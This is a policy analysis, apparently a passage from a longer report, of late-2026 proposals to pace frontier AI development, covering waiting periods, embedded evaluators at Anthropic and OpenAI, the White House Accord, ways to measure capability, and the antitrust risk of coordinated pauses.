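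In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations produce an AI that nobody can control, he argues, six waits of 14 days would delay the catastrophe by 84 days. He objects most to Amodei making the longer wait depend on competitors, because he thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", known in this debate as SURA.

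Häggström's principle is persuasive if Anthropic's own models are the main danger. It is less persuasive if other developers would reach the same point a few months later with weaker safeguards, which is what Anthropic argued when it rewrote its policy in February. But he does identify a position that changed little between February and November, which is that Anthropic will make modest sacrifices alone but large ones only if its rivals have to make them too.

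OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would let a developer pass each threshold only after it had demonstrated sufficient safeguards. The safeguards requirement resembles Amodei's fifth principle. OpenAI calls the proposal a starting point for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) thought the proposal amounted to saying there are no limits. That criticism is harsh on the safeguards requirement but fair about an "evolving" limit, which restrains nobody until someone decides what it is and who can raise it.

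David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to benefit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The two had argued in August over whether Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

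Amodei has the stronger case on the waiting period, which would burden the leading developers most and give the others time to catch up. Sacks has a stronger case on licensed testing, since large companies can afford it more easily than a small company that has just reached the frontier. Thresholds could also protect the leading developers' position if those developers helped to write them. A law with an independent agency would reduce that danger, but the agency would need experts, and many of the people who can test frontier models work for the developers or depend on them for access.

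### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier clauses about rivals left each company to judge its competitors from outside. OpenAI had to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards were weaker, and Anthropic needed "strong evidence" that its competitors were careful. An embedded evaluator can look at training logs, talk to staff and check that a filter is running. An evaluator with that access might have noticed long before eleven months had passed that Anthropic's contractors were using its models without biological weapons filters.

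Both companies admitted evaluators in the autumn. Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, with six staff, and later SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
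| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but gave other evaluators narrower rights in October | Evaluators publish independently |
| What the company may withhold | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle judge them by one standard and report whether each was keeping its promises, without revealing either company's secrets. This comes close to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. But neither set of published terms appears to give a rival the right to know whether a company is keeping its promises. The rival has to wait for a public report, and a delay of two or three months would matter when the companies are only a few months apart.

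Better evidence about rivals would allow Anthropic's matching clause to take effect more often. In the earlier example with four rivals, the clause took effect in only 10 percent of cases, partly because Anthropic could recognise a careful rival only 70 percent of the time. If evaluators raised that rate to 95 percent, the clause would take effect in 33 percent of cases. Perfect evidence would raise this only to 41 percent, the chance that all four rivals are careful.

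Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can report a problem but can't make Anthropic fix it, and it depends on Anthropic's continued cooperation for access. Amodei's third principle would give evaluators a legal basis, and his second would give someone the power to act on their findings.

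The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends part of this arrangement to more companies. Developers signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence." On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

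The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. An auditor could still start with the promises in each company's safety framework, but those differ, so two companies could both pass even if one protects its models much less than the other. The Accord may build mutual trust mainly through its membership. It includes Google and SpaceX, whose leaders had endorsed pacing without saying what they would do, and Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed Amodei's September call.

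### What a pacing agreement would have to measure

Evaluators can only check conduct that an agreement defines, and "slower" is hard to define. A simple rule would cap the computation used to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave reasons to doubt that this would work. Better algorithms, rather than larger training runs, have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in California's law.

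Suppose an agreement capped every training run at 10²⁶ operations, and better methods let developers do five times as much with the same computing power each year. After two years, a developer that obeyed the cap could train a model that would take 25 times as much computing power today. The cap would slow progress somewhat, but by less each year. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have usually been too high, so rivals couldn't check compliance with even this rule without access to company records.

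Measuring computing power might still be useful for limiting the total a company uses for experiments, the option Amodei likes less. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because researchers need it to test new ideas, so this limit would also slow the search for better algorithms. Evaluators could count chips and check records of their use. They would also have to decide which experiments the limit covers, since an agreement that slowed safety research as much as everything else would waste the time it gained.

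OpenAI's proposal refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The measure is precise and hard to dispute if everyone uses the same hidden text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, and a limit on perplexity alone would not capture that improvement.

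For Amodei's waiting period, evaluators would instead have to measure whether a new model is "significantly" more capable than the last. A developer could avoid the wait by giving its own researchers a series of improved models, each with gains too small to count. The agreement would have to require comparing each model with the one in use at a fixed earlier date, as well as with the one before it. Evaluators would also have to distinguish capability research from safety research during the wait, although the same coding assistant may help with both.

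The fifth principle is the most demanding, since it requires measuring both safeguards and capabilities and deciding whether they match. Even with Anthropic's private data, METR struggled to say whether the company had crossed one threshold, for automated research. If several developers used the same tests, they would make the same mistakes, which would be fairer than the present arrangement, but the results could still be wrong.

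### Why an agreed pause could be illegal

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a coordinated pause by AI developers may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

The main American antitrust law is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their effects on competition. But if competitors simply agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually rule the agreement illegal without hearing arguments that it did some good. Customers who win such a case can collect three times their losses, and executives can go to prison.

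A court might see a pause as a limit on output, because the few companies that can build the best models would be agreeing to supply them later. Limiting research instead of sales wouldn't necessarily make the agreement legal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers would have a better chance if they could show that an agreement improved competition, for example by helping customers tell safe products from unsafe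 ones.

The risk therefore varies widely with the design. These ratings are rough because no court appears to have ruled on an AI pause.

| Design | Likely antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses by its own decision | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Developers share safety research or adopt common tests | Low | They still compete on models |
| An independent body sets safety standards that a model must meet | Moderate | Courts would weigh benefits, but the standard could exclude rivals |
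| Developers agree to stop training for a fixed period | High | It looks like a direct limit on output |
| A law requires every developer to pause | Very low | Developers obey the government, not each other |

Even a competitor-dependent clause carries some legal risk. A promise to delay a model for as long as rivals delay theirs resembles a public offer to those rivals, and American regulators have objected to such offers when they concerned prices. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive used an analyst call to signal terms for ending a price war. A clause about safeguards is much easier to defend than one about prices. But a company's lawyers might still prefer vague wording to reduce the risk, and vague wording makes such clauses hard for rivals to trust.

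Altman is right that developers needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to use auditors and safety cases, because each company can adopt these alone. But an agreed limit on speed is one of the forms of coordination that, as Amodei says, need government support.

Anthropic has asked regulators to issue guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. Guidance would be quick, but it generally doesn't stop private customers from suing. The Lawfare article recommends that policymakers protect cooperation on safety more clearly, which Congress could do by exempting specified agreements. A narrow exemption would cover safety measures under government supervision and expire unless Congress renewed it. A broad one could let the same few companies coordinate on prices or shut out newcomers.

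The government could also sponsor the agreement. It did this with medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic under the Defense Production Act, and gave them a defence against antitrust claims. Amodei's proposed law would remove most of the antitrust problem, because an agency would impose the wait, so developers wouldn't have to agree on anything. Developers can lobby for the law together, since American law protects joint appeals to the government, even appeals for limits on competition.

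### The six questions applied to the package

Earlier clauses mostly changed how one developer would respond to another. The proposals of late 2026 combine voluntary steps, the Accord and a possible law, and the answers to the six questions differ among the three parts.

| Question | Anthropic's voluntary steps | White House Accord | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does it move safeguards? | Up | Up | Up |
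| What triggers it? | A new model that advances the frontier, or safeguards that aren't ready | Fixed dates | A new frontier model or a capability threshold |
| Who checks? | Anthropic, with evaluators inside | Auditors the companies hire | An agency or licensed third parties |
| Is there a floor? | A 14-day wait, which Anthropic can change | Minimum standards due in January | Yes, and states could raise it |
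| Must its use be public? | Only partly, through evaluators' reports | Depends on the standards | Developers would disclose serious incidents |
| Does it reward careful rivals? | Slightly | Somewhat, if all six comply | Yes, because fast rivals would have to wait too |

None of the three proposals lets a developer lower its safeguards because a rival is careless, which is a clear improvement on the clauses of 2024 and 2025. But those clauses remain, so OpenAI could hire an auditor under the Accord and still use its marginal risk clause, unless the January standards rule that out.

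Only the law would change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. If an agency can block a model, a developer that skips its safeguards to release sooner loses the release. Congress hasn't passed such a law, and the Democrats who made AI regulation a priority don't take control until January 2027.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. Four waits of 60 days add up to eight months, so a strict speed limit could use up much of that lead within a year if Chinese developers kept their present pace. Amodei proposes tighter export controls on chips to slow China while American companies wait. That might preserve the lead, but it would also make China less willing to join the global agreement in his third step.
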